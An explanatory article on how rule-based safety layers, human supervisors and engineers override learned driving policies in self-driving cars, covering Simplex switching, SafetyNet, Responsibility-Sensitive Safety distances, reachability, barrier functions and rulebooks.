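# Overriding a self-driving car's learned decisions: the case for and against intervention by rules and people

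## What is a learned driving policy, and who or what can overrule it?

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. In many current cars, that software is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers that engineers set by training the network on driving data. A network that turns what the car senses into driving is called a learned policy. Its output may be control commands, such as a steering angle, or a trajectory, the path and speeds the car plans for the next few seconds. A rule, a person in the car, a remote worker or an engineer who later changes the software can replace that output when it looks dangerous. Each replacement is called an override, and companies disagree about how much overriding a well-trained network needs.

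A self-driving car is travelling at 30 km/h on a two-lane street with a solid centre line, and a truck has stalled ahead of it in the right-hand lane. The policy outputs a trajectory in which the car slows, crosses partly over the line to pass the truck, and returns to its lane. Most human drivers would do the same after checking the road ahead. The manoeuvre may be illegal, and it may kill someone if the truck hides an oncoming motorcycle.

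### From sensors to steering

Older self-driving cars dealt with the truck in stages, each handled by a separate module. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. A localization module matches the data to a detailed stored map to locate the car. A perception module finds and labels the objects around the car, including the stationary truck. A prediction module forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds, which is easy for a stalled truck and much harder for a cyclist next to it. The planning module then produces a trajectory, and the control module converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

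In the truck case, the car's behaviour depends almost entirely on the planner. Somebody must have written down what a solid line forbids and when, if ever, the car may cross it. If nobody wrote an exception, the car stays behind the truck. That may be silly, but an engineer can open the log, find the rule responsible and change it.

The main attraction of the modular design was that it was easy to debug. Its weakness, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, was that unusual situations on the street never run out, and engineers could spend years adding rules for them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) add in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that the modules were optimized for different goals. Engineers tuned the perception module for its average detection score and the planner for safety and comfort, but a perception module with a good average score can still miss a truck that the car needs to avoid.

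The older modules often contained neural networks too. Engineers mainly hand-wrote the planner and the formats in which modules passed results to each other. End-to-end training removes those hand-written formats. Engineers train the whole system together, from camera images to driving output, and use errors in the final driving to adjust every part of the network. If the network outputs a trajectory, a checker can examine several seconds of intended movement before the car drives any of it, rather than the single instant covered by a steering command.

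### Training by imitation and by reinforcement

Imitation is the simpler method. Engineers record a human driver and pair the sensor data at each moment, *s*, with the driver's action, *a*. They then adjust the network's numbers, *θ*, to minimise the average of a loss ℓ(π_θ(*s*), *a*), which measures the gap between the network's action, π_θ(*s*), and the driver's. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, used about the simplest version possible at the chip company Nvidia. Their *s* was a single camera image, *a* was one divided by the turning radius (so driving straight is zero), and ℓ was the squared difference.

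A network that learns by copying good drivers sees few examples of how to get out of trouble. If it steers slightly wrong, the camera shows a view that is rare in the training data, the next output is a little worse, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a good deal of later research to this problem. Nvidia's engineers countered it by shifting and rotating the recorded images, as if the car had strayed, and labelling each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. An imitating network can also learn a false correlation. For instance, it might associate crossing a solid line with the brake lights of a car ahead that happened to be crossing it too.

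In reinforcement learning, the network learns from rewards and penalties for the results of its own driving, rather than by copying a human driver. It usually trains in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, and its parameters are adjusted to favor actions that lead to higher rewards. In the 2024 revision of their survey, Chen and colleagues found no end-to-end driving network trained by reinforcement that performed competitively with one trained by imitation. They warned that simple rewards for making progress and avoiding collisions might encourage risky driving. They also noted that reinforcement could improve a network that had first learned by imitation. This combination has since become common, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Imitation makes the network competent, and reinforcement then trains it on rare and dangerous cases. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025),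 from Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, reports using reinforcement learning in simulation to train the software that drives the company's robotaxis.

Whichever method engineers use, training produces no written reasons for what the car does. The code that runs a trained network multiplies, adds and passes results along, using the same instructions whether the car stops behind the truck or goes round it. The difference comes entirely from the sensor data and the trained numbers, and each trained number affects the response to many scenes. Nvidia's 2016 network had about 250,000 of these numbers, and Bojarski and colleagues could not cleanly separate the parts that detected the road from the parts that steered. They could plot what the early layers responded to, and the outline of an unpaved road showed up clearly, although nobody had trained the network to find roads. Such plots are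 useful evidence of what the network detects, but they don't explain why it steered a particular way.

### From ALVINN to the fleets of 2026

The idea is decades old. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network with 29 hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output) that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and an even coarser laser range image, and chose one of 45 directions of turn. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads because collecting enough real ones was impractical. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunshine. A conventional image-processing system at the same university drove the same course twice as fast, but it had taken many months to program and tune, while ALVINN's training took half an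 hour. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, also by Pomerleau, reported that a later version learned from human driving instead, in under five minutes of watching a person at the wheel.

Nvidia's 2016 car brought the approach into ordinary traffic, after training on fewer than 100 hours of human driving. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It controlled only the steering. For their simulator tests, Bojarski and colleagues assumed that each human takeover lasts six seconds; at that rate, 98% means one takeover every five minutes. The car could not have handled the stalled truck, because the engineers had trained it only on recordings of drivers keeping to a lane.

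Tesla brought the change to a mass-market product in 2024. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written C++ code for city streets with a single end-to-end network, according to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla did not complete the switch until the end of that September. When Elon Musk demonstrated the new version at a roundabout, he told viewers that "there is no line of code that says there is a roundabout", as quoted by InsideEVs.

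By the middle of 2026 many developers were using at least some end-to-end learning, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). The London company Wayve has built its whole business on it. Networks have also grown. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) reports that the model Nvidia presented at a Tokyo-organised industry summit in September has 34 billion parameters, cut to about 2 billion for use in a car. The same model can give reasons for its driving in words, but these are another output of the trained network, so engineers still have to test whether they match what produced the trajectory.

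"End-to-end" describes how a network is trained, and a network with separate modules can still be trained this way, as Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's system has three large learned parts. One fuses sensor data into objects quickly and precisely, another interprets unusual scenes more slowly, and a decoder combines their outputs into predictions and a trajectory. During training, error signals flow back from the decoder through the other two parts. Guan and colleagues also define the term broadly enough to include systems with readable intermediate results. An engineer at Waymo can therefore check whether the car detected a truck, even though no rule explains why the trajectory went around it.

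### What "risky" can mean

Someone who calls the plan to pass the truck risky may mean that it is likely to cause a crash, that it is illegal, or that it is unlike what a careful driver would do. People often switch between these meanings, and arguments about overriding a car's decisions go wrong when they do.

Suppose a self-driving car crosses a solid line at walking pace to pass a stopped truck. If the street is empty and the view is clear, a crash is very unlikely and a careful driver would do the same, but crossing the line may still be an offence, depending on the local traffic code and its exceptions for obstructions. If a motorcycle is hidden from the sensors behind the truck, the same trajectory is likely to end in a crash. Waiting behind the truck for forty minutes would be legal and unlikely to cause a serious collision, but no careful driver would do it.

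Imitation learning trains a policy to drive like the recorded drivers, who are not always careful or law-abiding. InsideEVs noted that in Tesla's version 12 demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the painted marking without fully stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, answered that only 0.5% of people actually stop. Teslarati reported that Elluswamy has also given briefly entering an empty oncoming lane as an example of the value judgments a network can learn from human data. Reinforcement learning can penalise collisions and offences directly, but only those that occur in the simulator and are included in the reward.

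An override can likewise remove one kind of risk and create another. A rule that cars may never cross a solid line prevents illegal crossings but strands the car in traffic. If the oncoming lane was empty, this is a false override, meaning that it blocked a plan that would have been safe.

### Four points of override

The fastest override is a rule inside the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every planned trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and intervenes when a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. Such software is called a safety layer, and the manoeuvre that follows a rejected plan, such as braking to a stop behind the truck, is called the fallback. "Rule" is a slightly loose term for this layer, because Waymo calls it AI-based and uses reinforcement learning in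 it. In a related Nvidia design, a conventional system and a learned one each produce a trajectory, and an arbitration layer selects between them. These checks must run in milliseconds. Nvidia's 2016 network ran at 30 frames a second, so a check that keeps up with it has about 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 km/h moves less than 30 centimetres.

A person in the car is far slower but can notice things that no rule mentions, such as the truck driver waving traffic past. Whether such a person is available depends on the car's level of automation, which the engineering association SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla sells its supervised system on these terms.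 From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 driver may look away but has to respond when the car asks for help. A Level 4 car must reach a safe state without anyone's help, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. Level 5 has no such restriction, and no car has reached it.

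The levels describe a feature in use, so one car can be at Level 4 on a mapped motorway and Level 2 in the side streets. They don't specify whether a passenger could physically intervene. When Tesla started its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the passenger seat. By August 2026 the Austin cars appeared to be running unsupervised (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The Cybercab that Tesla wants to sell to private buyers has no steering wheel (Dow, October 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*), so nobody aboard can correct its steering.

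The remaining people who can intervene work remotely. In remote assistance, a worker advises the car or answers its question while it keeps driving itself, for example by confirming that the truck has broken down and the car should go round it. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes or accelerates over a data connection, so any delay in the video or the commands delays the car's response. SAE added both terms to its standard in 2021, when an interviewer for SAE International (2021) described them as somewhat over the horizon. In 2025, remote staff watched the cars in Tesla's Austin pilot and could intervene. A remote worker is more useful with the truck than with the motorcycle, because a stopped car can wait for an answer.

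An engineer acts last, often weeks after the event, and changes what every car in the fleet will do at the next stalled truck. At Waymo, this process begins with an automated critic, a separate model that searches driving records for poor behaviour. The company generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the policy on them, tests the result in simulation and releases it once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Developers can use people's overrides in a similar process. Nebot and Berrio Perez list drivers' corrections among the training signals that developers can use at scale without paying anyone to label each frame of video.

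## How does a rule-based layer decide to overrule the network?

Engineers were backing up complicated controllers with simple ones well before neural networks drove cars. The usual design is called Simplex, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a switch that puts one of the two in charge. In a self-driving car, the learned policy is the capable controller. The simple one might only brake the car to a stop in its lane.

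### When to switch

The rule-based layer has to take over before the car breaks a safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, in which the vehicle is within its limits now, from recoverable states, in which the plain controller can keep it within them indefinitely. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is unsafe even though it hasn't hit the wall yet.

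The boundary is easy to calculate for a car braking in a straight line. At speed *v* and braking rate *b*, the car stops after *v*²/2*b*, which is 8.7 metres at 30 km/h and 4 m/s². The plain controller can therefore still stop the car from nine metres short of the stalled truck but not from eight, even though at that point the car hasn't hit anything yet.

The switch therefore has to predict one step ahead. In the procedure that Hobbs and colleagues set out, it calculates where the policy's command would put the car a fraction of a second later. If the plain controller could still recover from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the plain controller takes over at once, while it can still recover. If the switch repeats this check at every step, and its model of the car is right, the car never leaves the recoverable states, whatever the policy outputs.

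Engineers can work out in advance which states the car can recover from, but this becomes very hard for complicated vehicles. They can instead have the car simulate the recovery manoeuvre as it drives and check that it ends somewhere the car can stay, such as stopped in a safe place. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that with such checks, even the backup controller needs no advance verification. If the backup controller fails to produce a safe new plan, the vehicle can follow the last plan that passed the checks.

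A large part of the appeal is that the proof doesn't depend on how the policy works, so a company can retrain its network every week without redoing the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues add that the switch is no substitute for some confidence in the policy itself.

They also describe a case in which the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software called Auto GCAS calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up. Its designers had ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The reason was practical, since one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore measured when pilots themselves felt they had to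 pull up, and accepted an intervention as justified only if less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late, by which point an alert pilot would already have acted.

The switch also needs a rule for handing control back to the policy. If it does this as soon as the danger clears, the policy may repeat the same bad command and the car may lurch between the two controllers. A latched switch avoids this by keeping the plain controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

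### The SafetyNet algorithm

Simplex doesn't specify what to check on a city street or what to do instead of braking. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, gave a simple answer to both in *SafetyNet* (2021) and tried it in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers aboard. Their learned policy took in a list of detected road users, a detailed map, the traffic lights and the route, rather than camera images, and produced a trajectory. A safety layer then handled the trajectory as follows.

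1. It checks that the car can physically drive the trajectory. Acceleration, curvature, steering rate and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) must all stay within bounds that the engineers obtained from vehicle tests.
2. It checks legality. The trajectory fails if it runs a stop sign or a red light, violates another road user's right of way, or leaves the drivable surface.
3. It checks for collisions by comparing each planned position with where a separate prediction module expects the other road users to be at that moment. An overlap fails, and so does too short a distance or too little time to a collision.
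4. If the trajectory passes every check, the car drives it unchanged. A single failure is enough to reject it.
5. After a rejection, the layer generates a set of alternatives that follow the lanes. Some hold a speed, some hold a distance to the vehicle ahead, and some are emergency stops. Each goes through the same checks.
6. Among the alternatives that pass, the layer picks the one with the smallest distance ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖ from the policy's plan, where τ̄ is the rejected trajectory and τᵢ is a candidate.

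In the last step, the layer selects the alternative most similar to the plan it has just rejected, rather than the safest one. This makes sense if the policy is usually nearly right, because a small correction keeps most of what it learned about moving with traffic, but less so if the plan failed because the policy had misread the whole scene.

The policy's plan to cross the solid line around the stalled truck might well pass. SafetyNet's legal checks don't cover solid lines, so the plan is acceptable as long as the map marks the oncoming lane as drivable and no detected vehicle is coming. If a motorcycle is coming and the prediction module accounts for it, the plan fails at step 3. The alternatives follow the lane, so the car will probably slow down and stop behind the truck.

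The layer prevented most of the policy's collisions in simulation, but Vitelli and colleagues show one situation it handled badly. An approved trajectory had brought the car close to the dividing line. Then an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer leave a comfortable gap between the two vehicles. Each plan had been acceptable when the layer checked it, but none of the listed checks tested whether a good fallback would still exist one step later, which is what the recoverable states in Simplex are meant to ensure.

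### Deriving a safe following distance

A collision check needs a minimum safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) derived one at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an attempt to express the legal duty of reasonable care in formulas. The model is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, since no car can guarantee that others won't hit it.

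Take two cars in one lane. The front car may brake hard at any time, and the rear car must be able to stop without hitting it. The derivation uses six quantities:

- *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- *b*₁ is the least braking the rear car will apply after the delay.
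- *b*₂ is the hardest braking the front car will apply.

In the worst case, the rear car is speeding up when the front car brakes. During the response time it covers *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*₁ + *a*ρ. It then needs another (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/2*b*₁ to stop. The front car meanwhile travels *v*₂²/2*b*₂ before it stops, and this distance counts in the rear car's favour. The gap has to cover the difference:

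*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/2*b*₁ − *v*₂²/2*b*₂

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and reaches 21 m/s. The front car stops in 25 m. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 55.1 m to stop, and the safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 36.75 m, and the safe distance falls to 22.0 m.

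When the cars are 30 metres apart, the layer intervenes under the assumption of 4 m/s² but not under 6 m/s², even though the cars, the road and the policy's plan are identical. The threshold is about 4.9 m/s², so raising the setting from 4.8 to 5 is enough to prevent the override.

The layer limits the car's acceleration but leaves the network free to choose within that limit. When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car may choose any acceleration up to *a* during the response time. After that, it must brake at *b*₁ or harder until the gap is safe again. Each nearby car sets one such limit, so the layer can calculate the limits one by one and apply the lowest. This keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic.

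The proof starts from the fact that the gap must shrink to *d* before the rear car can hit the front car. By definition, the required braking avoids a collision from distance *d*, so the cars either return to a safe gap or stop without touching. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) stresses that the test is useful because it uses only present speeds and distances to determine whether the car will be safe later, if the assumptions hold. The test also fits the older Simplex architecture. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), a Simplex switch moves to the braking response when the distance condition fails and returns control when the condition holds with a margin.

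*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same-lane rules in a theorem prover, software that checks every logical step. The proof does not settle whether the formula for following distance suits every pair of cars. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a case it misses. The original derivation compares where the cars come to rest and assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes. If the rear car has the stronger brakes, the cars can collide before they stop, even when its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. For example, if the rear car is travelling at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 1.6 m, ignoring response time. But the rear car gains 10 m on the front car before their speeds match. Koopman and colleagues added a term for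 such cases.

RSS treats sideways distance similarly, and it counts two cars as in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. A car passing the stalled truck must also keep a safe distance from oncoming traffic, which RSS calculates by adding both vehicles' stopping distances. Suppose the self-driving car pulls out at 8 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², while a motorcycle approaches at 14 m/s and its rider brakes at 3 m/s². If both have the same response time and acceleration as before, they need to be about 59 m apart. If the truck hides the motorcycle until it is 40 m away, they are already too close when the car first detects it. RSS has a rule requiring caution where visibility is limited, but applying it means choosing how fast a hidden vehicle might be going.

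### Reachable sets and barrier functions

RSS checks one worst case for each pair of vehicles, while reachability analysis covers every future that its assumptions allow. For each road user, the computer calculates everywhere that person or vehicle could be at each moment, given limits on speed, braking and steering. A trajectory passes if the car is never somewhere another road user could be at the same moment.

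The set of positions another car could reach grows quickly. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s² will be between 16 and 21 metres further on after one second. After three seconds, it could have stopped 25 metres on or be as far as 69 metres on. If the self-driving car had to avoid all of that space for its whole plan, it would hardly ever move in traffic.

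The usual solution is to apply the strict test only to an escape route. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car always holds a verified fail-safe trajectory, typically a stop. It looks for a desirable next move that will leave it with another such trajectory afterwards. If it finds none, it adapts the plan, and in the worst case it carries out the stop it already has. This is again the Simplex idea of recoverable states, with other road users included. The paper also notes that gentler stops take longer and so require predictions further ahead, which block more of the road. Softer emergency braking therefore makes the car drive more cautiously, and the evaluation used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

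Engineers can also shrink the sets by excluding illegal behaviour. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) does this for a road with a no-passing sign. It calculates where another car could go, then removes the places that car could reach only by breaking a traffic rule. This gives the self-driving car more room to drive, but the guarantee no longer holds if someone overtakes illegally.

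A control barrier function works with a single number instead. Call it *h*, the margin that remains before the car is in trouble, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle if the car performed its best emergency manoeuvre now. The rule is that *h* may not shrink too fast. In the step-by-step version,

*h*(next) − *h*(now) ≥ −γ·*h*(now)

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With a margin of 10 m and γ at 0.08, the car may use up 0.8 m of it in one step. At 0.55 it may use 5.5 m. As the margin gets smaller, so does the permitted loss, and the car slows its approach to the boundary without crossing it.

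If the policy's command satisfies the rule, the computer passes it on. Otherwise it solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the commands that satisfy the rule, the one closest to the policy's. A Simplex switch would replace the policy's command with full braking, whereas a barrier function might only reduce the throttle a little. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) worked out the method for lane keeping and for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance to the car ahead.

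The method works only if the brakes and steering can always satisfy the rule. A margin that shrinks slowly in the calculation is no help if the tyres can't deliver the braking. Opinions differ on comfort. Hobbs and colleagues describe switching as jerky and barrier functions as smooth, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) criticizes filters that chatter, or flip their output rapidly back and forth, and favours Simplex for computers with little power to spare. Many designs mix the methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the Simplex switch for learned controllers and suggests using real-time reachability to decide when it should act.

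### When the rules conflict

All of these checks either accept or reject a plan. When every available plan breaks some rule, they reject them all, but the car still has to do something. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the solution used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the supplier Aptiv.

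In a rulebook, each rule is a function that measures how badly a plan violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule can measure how long the car exceeds the limit and by how much. A collision rule can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so the car still brakes when it can no longer avoid the crash. The engineers then rank the rules. The computer compares two plans on the highest rule first and moves down only if they tie. Engineers may leave some rules unranked, and the planner is then free to choose between plans that differ only on those rules.

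One of Censi and colleagues' examples is a stationary vehicle in the lane, much like the stalled truck. In a simplified version, the car has three plans, and 1 marks a violation.

| Plan | Stays blocked | Crosses the line | Passes or waits too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait right behind the truck | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If "don't stay blocked" is the top rule, the car passes the truck rather than waiting behind it. It crosses the line if clearance ranks second, and squeezes past within its lane if lane keeping does. Censi and colleagues got these two behaviours when they ran both orders through nuTonomy's planner. If the truck leaves no room to squeeze past, the car crosses the line under either order. The car waits for as long as the truck is there only if the engineers rank lane keeping above "don't stay blocked".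 If a collision rule ranks above all the others, the car won't cross when a motorcycle is oncoming, provided it has detected the motorcycle.

The ranking is harder to defend when a crash is certain. In another of their tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 m ahead of a car doing 9.5 m/s, one of them driving the wrong way in the car's lane. The engineers had limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car could not stop in time. When the rules ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane because it had more distance to slow down before hitting the vehicle there. When the engineers ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, which may be better legally but worse for passengers.

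NuTonomy's production cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals. They argued that the public should set the priorities that concern safety and liability through regulation. NuTonomy used its rulebooks to plan the drive, not to check a neural network, but a safety layer could rank its fallback options in the same way.

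### What a guarantee assumes

Safety guarantees in this field always depend on assumptions. In the RSS example, a car that is assumed to be able to brake at 6 m/s² may follow at 22 metres. Suppose the road is wetter than the engineers allowed for and the car can manage only 4 m/s². If the front car then brakes as hard as the model permits, the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h), even though it follows the required response exactly. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover roads where the car can't brake at 6 m/s².

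Koopman and colleagues calculated that the safe distance between two cars at 25 m/s ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending only on how well each car can brake. The largest distance applies when a car on ice follows one with excellent grip. Engineers could assume this worst case everywhere, but requiring a 727 m gap on a dry summer day would be impractical. Koopman and colleagues therefore proposed splitting the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car must then recognise which set it is in, a step that none of the proofs covers.

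Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, trained an end-to-end policy in simulation to race on gentle corners, then moved it to tracks with sharp ones and added a barrier-function filter that assumed normal grip. The policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps without the filter and in none with it, whether the filter was cautious (γ = 0.08) or permissive (γ = 0.55). When they lowered the grip without updating the filter's assumption, the policy crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive filter but still finished every lap with the cautious one. On the normal track, the cautious filter had added about a second to a lap of roughly 30 seconds without preventing any more crashes.

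They also tested a filter that became more cautious whenever the policy's input looked unfamiliar. It finished all 60 laps on the slippery track and was half a second per lap faster than the cautious filter. But it could not sense grip. It slowed down at sharp corners because the policy had not trained on them, and low grip happened to matter most there. A slippery patch on a familiar straight would not have made it more cautious.

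Assumptions about other people involve the same trade-off. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes two extremes. If the layer assumes that every other driver is trying to hit the car, it will expect a collision every few seconds in dense traffic and reject every plan. If it assumes that they all obey the law perfectly, the car can drive freely but is exposed to anyone who doesn't. Practical systems assume something in between. *SanDRA* (2025), which puts a reachability check around a language model that makes driving decisions, guarantees freedom from collisions only while others behave consistently with its traffic rules and motion models. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the RSS proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *b*₂. Raising *b*₂ covers more cases but lengthens every gap. With no upper limit, the layer must treat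 each car ahead as if it were standing still, and the 22-metre gap grows to 47 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these values because they amount to a public decision about what drivers may expect of each other.

The rule-based layer also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the switch and the plain controller run in every cycle, and that one fault in a shared operating system can crash either.

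A more likely shared fault is in perception. RSS starts from the measured distance to the car in front, and reachability analysis starts from the measured positions of nearby road users. SafetyNet's collision check uses the same list of detected road users as the policy it supervises. If the motorcycle behind the truck is missing from that list, the policy plans to cross the line, the layer finds no overlap between the plan and any predicted position, and the car pulls out. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats both the policy and the layer meant to check it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted at least two independent sensing systems to be able to detect any object. This helps when a camera fails and a radar still works, but not when a truck hides the motorcycle from both.

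## Why do some companies insist on explicit rules and inspectable parts?

Although a safety layer can share the policy's blind spots, several companies won't put a learned policy on the road without explicit checks. Waymo calls its validation layer "non-negotiable" for running driverless cars at scale. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, built and tested fully end-to-end networks before choosing a different design, as Bagnell reported in *AI Transparency* (2024).

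These companies all depend heavily on neural networks. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, even argues that hand-written logic alone is bound to fail. When a car changes lanes on a freeway, for example, no simple rule settles whether a tight gap is big enough or whether a driver who slows down slightly is making room. But Aurora and the others want certain limits to hold whatever the network outputs, and they want engineers to be able to see the cause when something goes wrong.

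### Where each company puts its rules

Waymo's validation layer can only check a trajectory against things it can identify, such as a lane edge or a pedestrian. Waymo therefore has its driving model output a readable description of the objects in the scene, their attributes and the road layout. It also uses this description in simulation and to grade the car's driving. The parts of the model also pass each other embeddings, long lists of learned numbers that carry more detail but no engineer can read directly.

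Aurora builds its rules into the choice of trajectory. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, calls this design a proposer-ranker architecture.

1. The proposer generates many possible trajectories, leaving out any that the truck could not physically drive.
2. The ranker gives each one a score. Aurora trains it on recordings of expert drivers, so that what an expert would probably do scores highest.
3. The ranker also applies what Aurora calls invariants, rules that must hold at all times. For example, the truck must not leave the roadway.
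4. The truck starts to follow the trajectory with the highest score, and the process repeats many times a second.

In SafetyNet, the policy chose one plan, and the safety layer replaced it if it failed the layer's checks. Aurora's ranker compares many plans from the start, so if one breaks an invariant, there may be another that a good driver might also have chosen. According to Bagnell, many of the invariants are for very rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down an interstate. Training data is scarcest for these events, and even expert drivers may react badly because they have never seen one.

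Torc, which plans to launch self-driving trucks in 2027, trains its perception, prediction and planning modules together, using reinforcement learning. It then adds hand-coded rule-based models and an arbitration step to stop the learned modules from breaking the basic rules of driving. Mobileye's explicit part is RSS, the safe-distance model described above.

Nvidia goes further by pairing its end-to-end stack (a stack is a complete set of driving software) with a second, safety-certified one that does its own perception and planning. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes the second as a "parallel classical safety stack". This addresses common-cause failure better than a layer that uses the policy's list of objects. If the end-to-end network overlooks a motorcycle in plain view, the classical software may still detect it, though it may not if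 both stacks rely on the same muddy camera.

### The argument, and how well it holds up

The companies' case for explicit rules comes down to four claims:

- A network's rare mistakes are hard to train away, and it is hard to show that they are gone.
- Engineers can read a rule and test it on its own.
- They can also test a part on its own if it has a known job, such as reporting the colour of a traffic light.
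- When a company writes a rule down, other people can find out who chose it and object.

The claim about rare mistakes is partly statistical. Suppose a policy runs one red light in 100,000. For engineers to be 95% confident that a retrained version does so less often, it must handle about 300,000 red lights in a row without a mistake (3/*p*, where *p* is the old error rate). If they retrain it again to fix something else, they strictly need to start over, because the new training may have changed how the network responds to red lights. Both Urmson and Torc compare this to whack-a-mole. Torc adds that when engineers retrain a black-box network on data about one problem, they can't be sure they have fixed it.

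A rule that stops the truck at every light detected as red avoids most of this work, but only because engineers anticipated red lights. Waymo gives an example where a rule might not help, in which a vehicle is on fire ahead but there is a clear lane past it. A check of free space and lane boundaries would approve driving past. Waymo relies on a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to suggest turning around or taking another route. Rules therefore protect well against the rare events that engineers foresee, and the network has to handle the rest. The companies' complaint about whack-a-mole also applies to rules, as the older modular cars showed.

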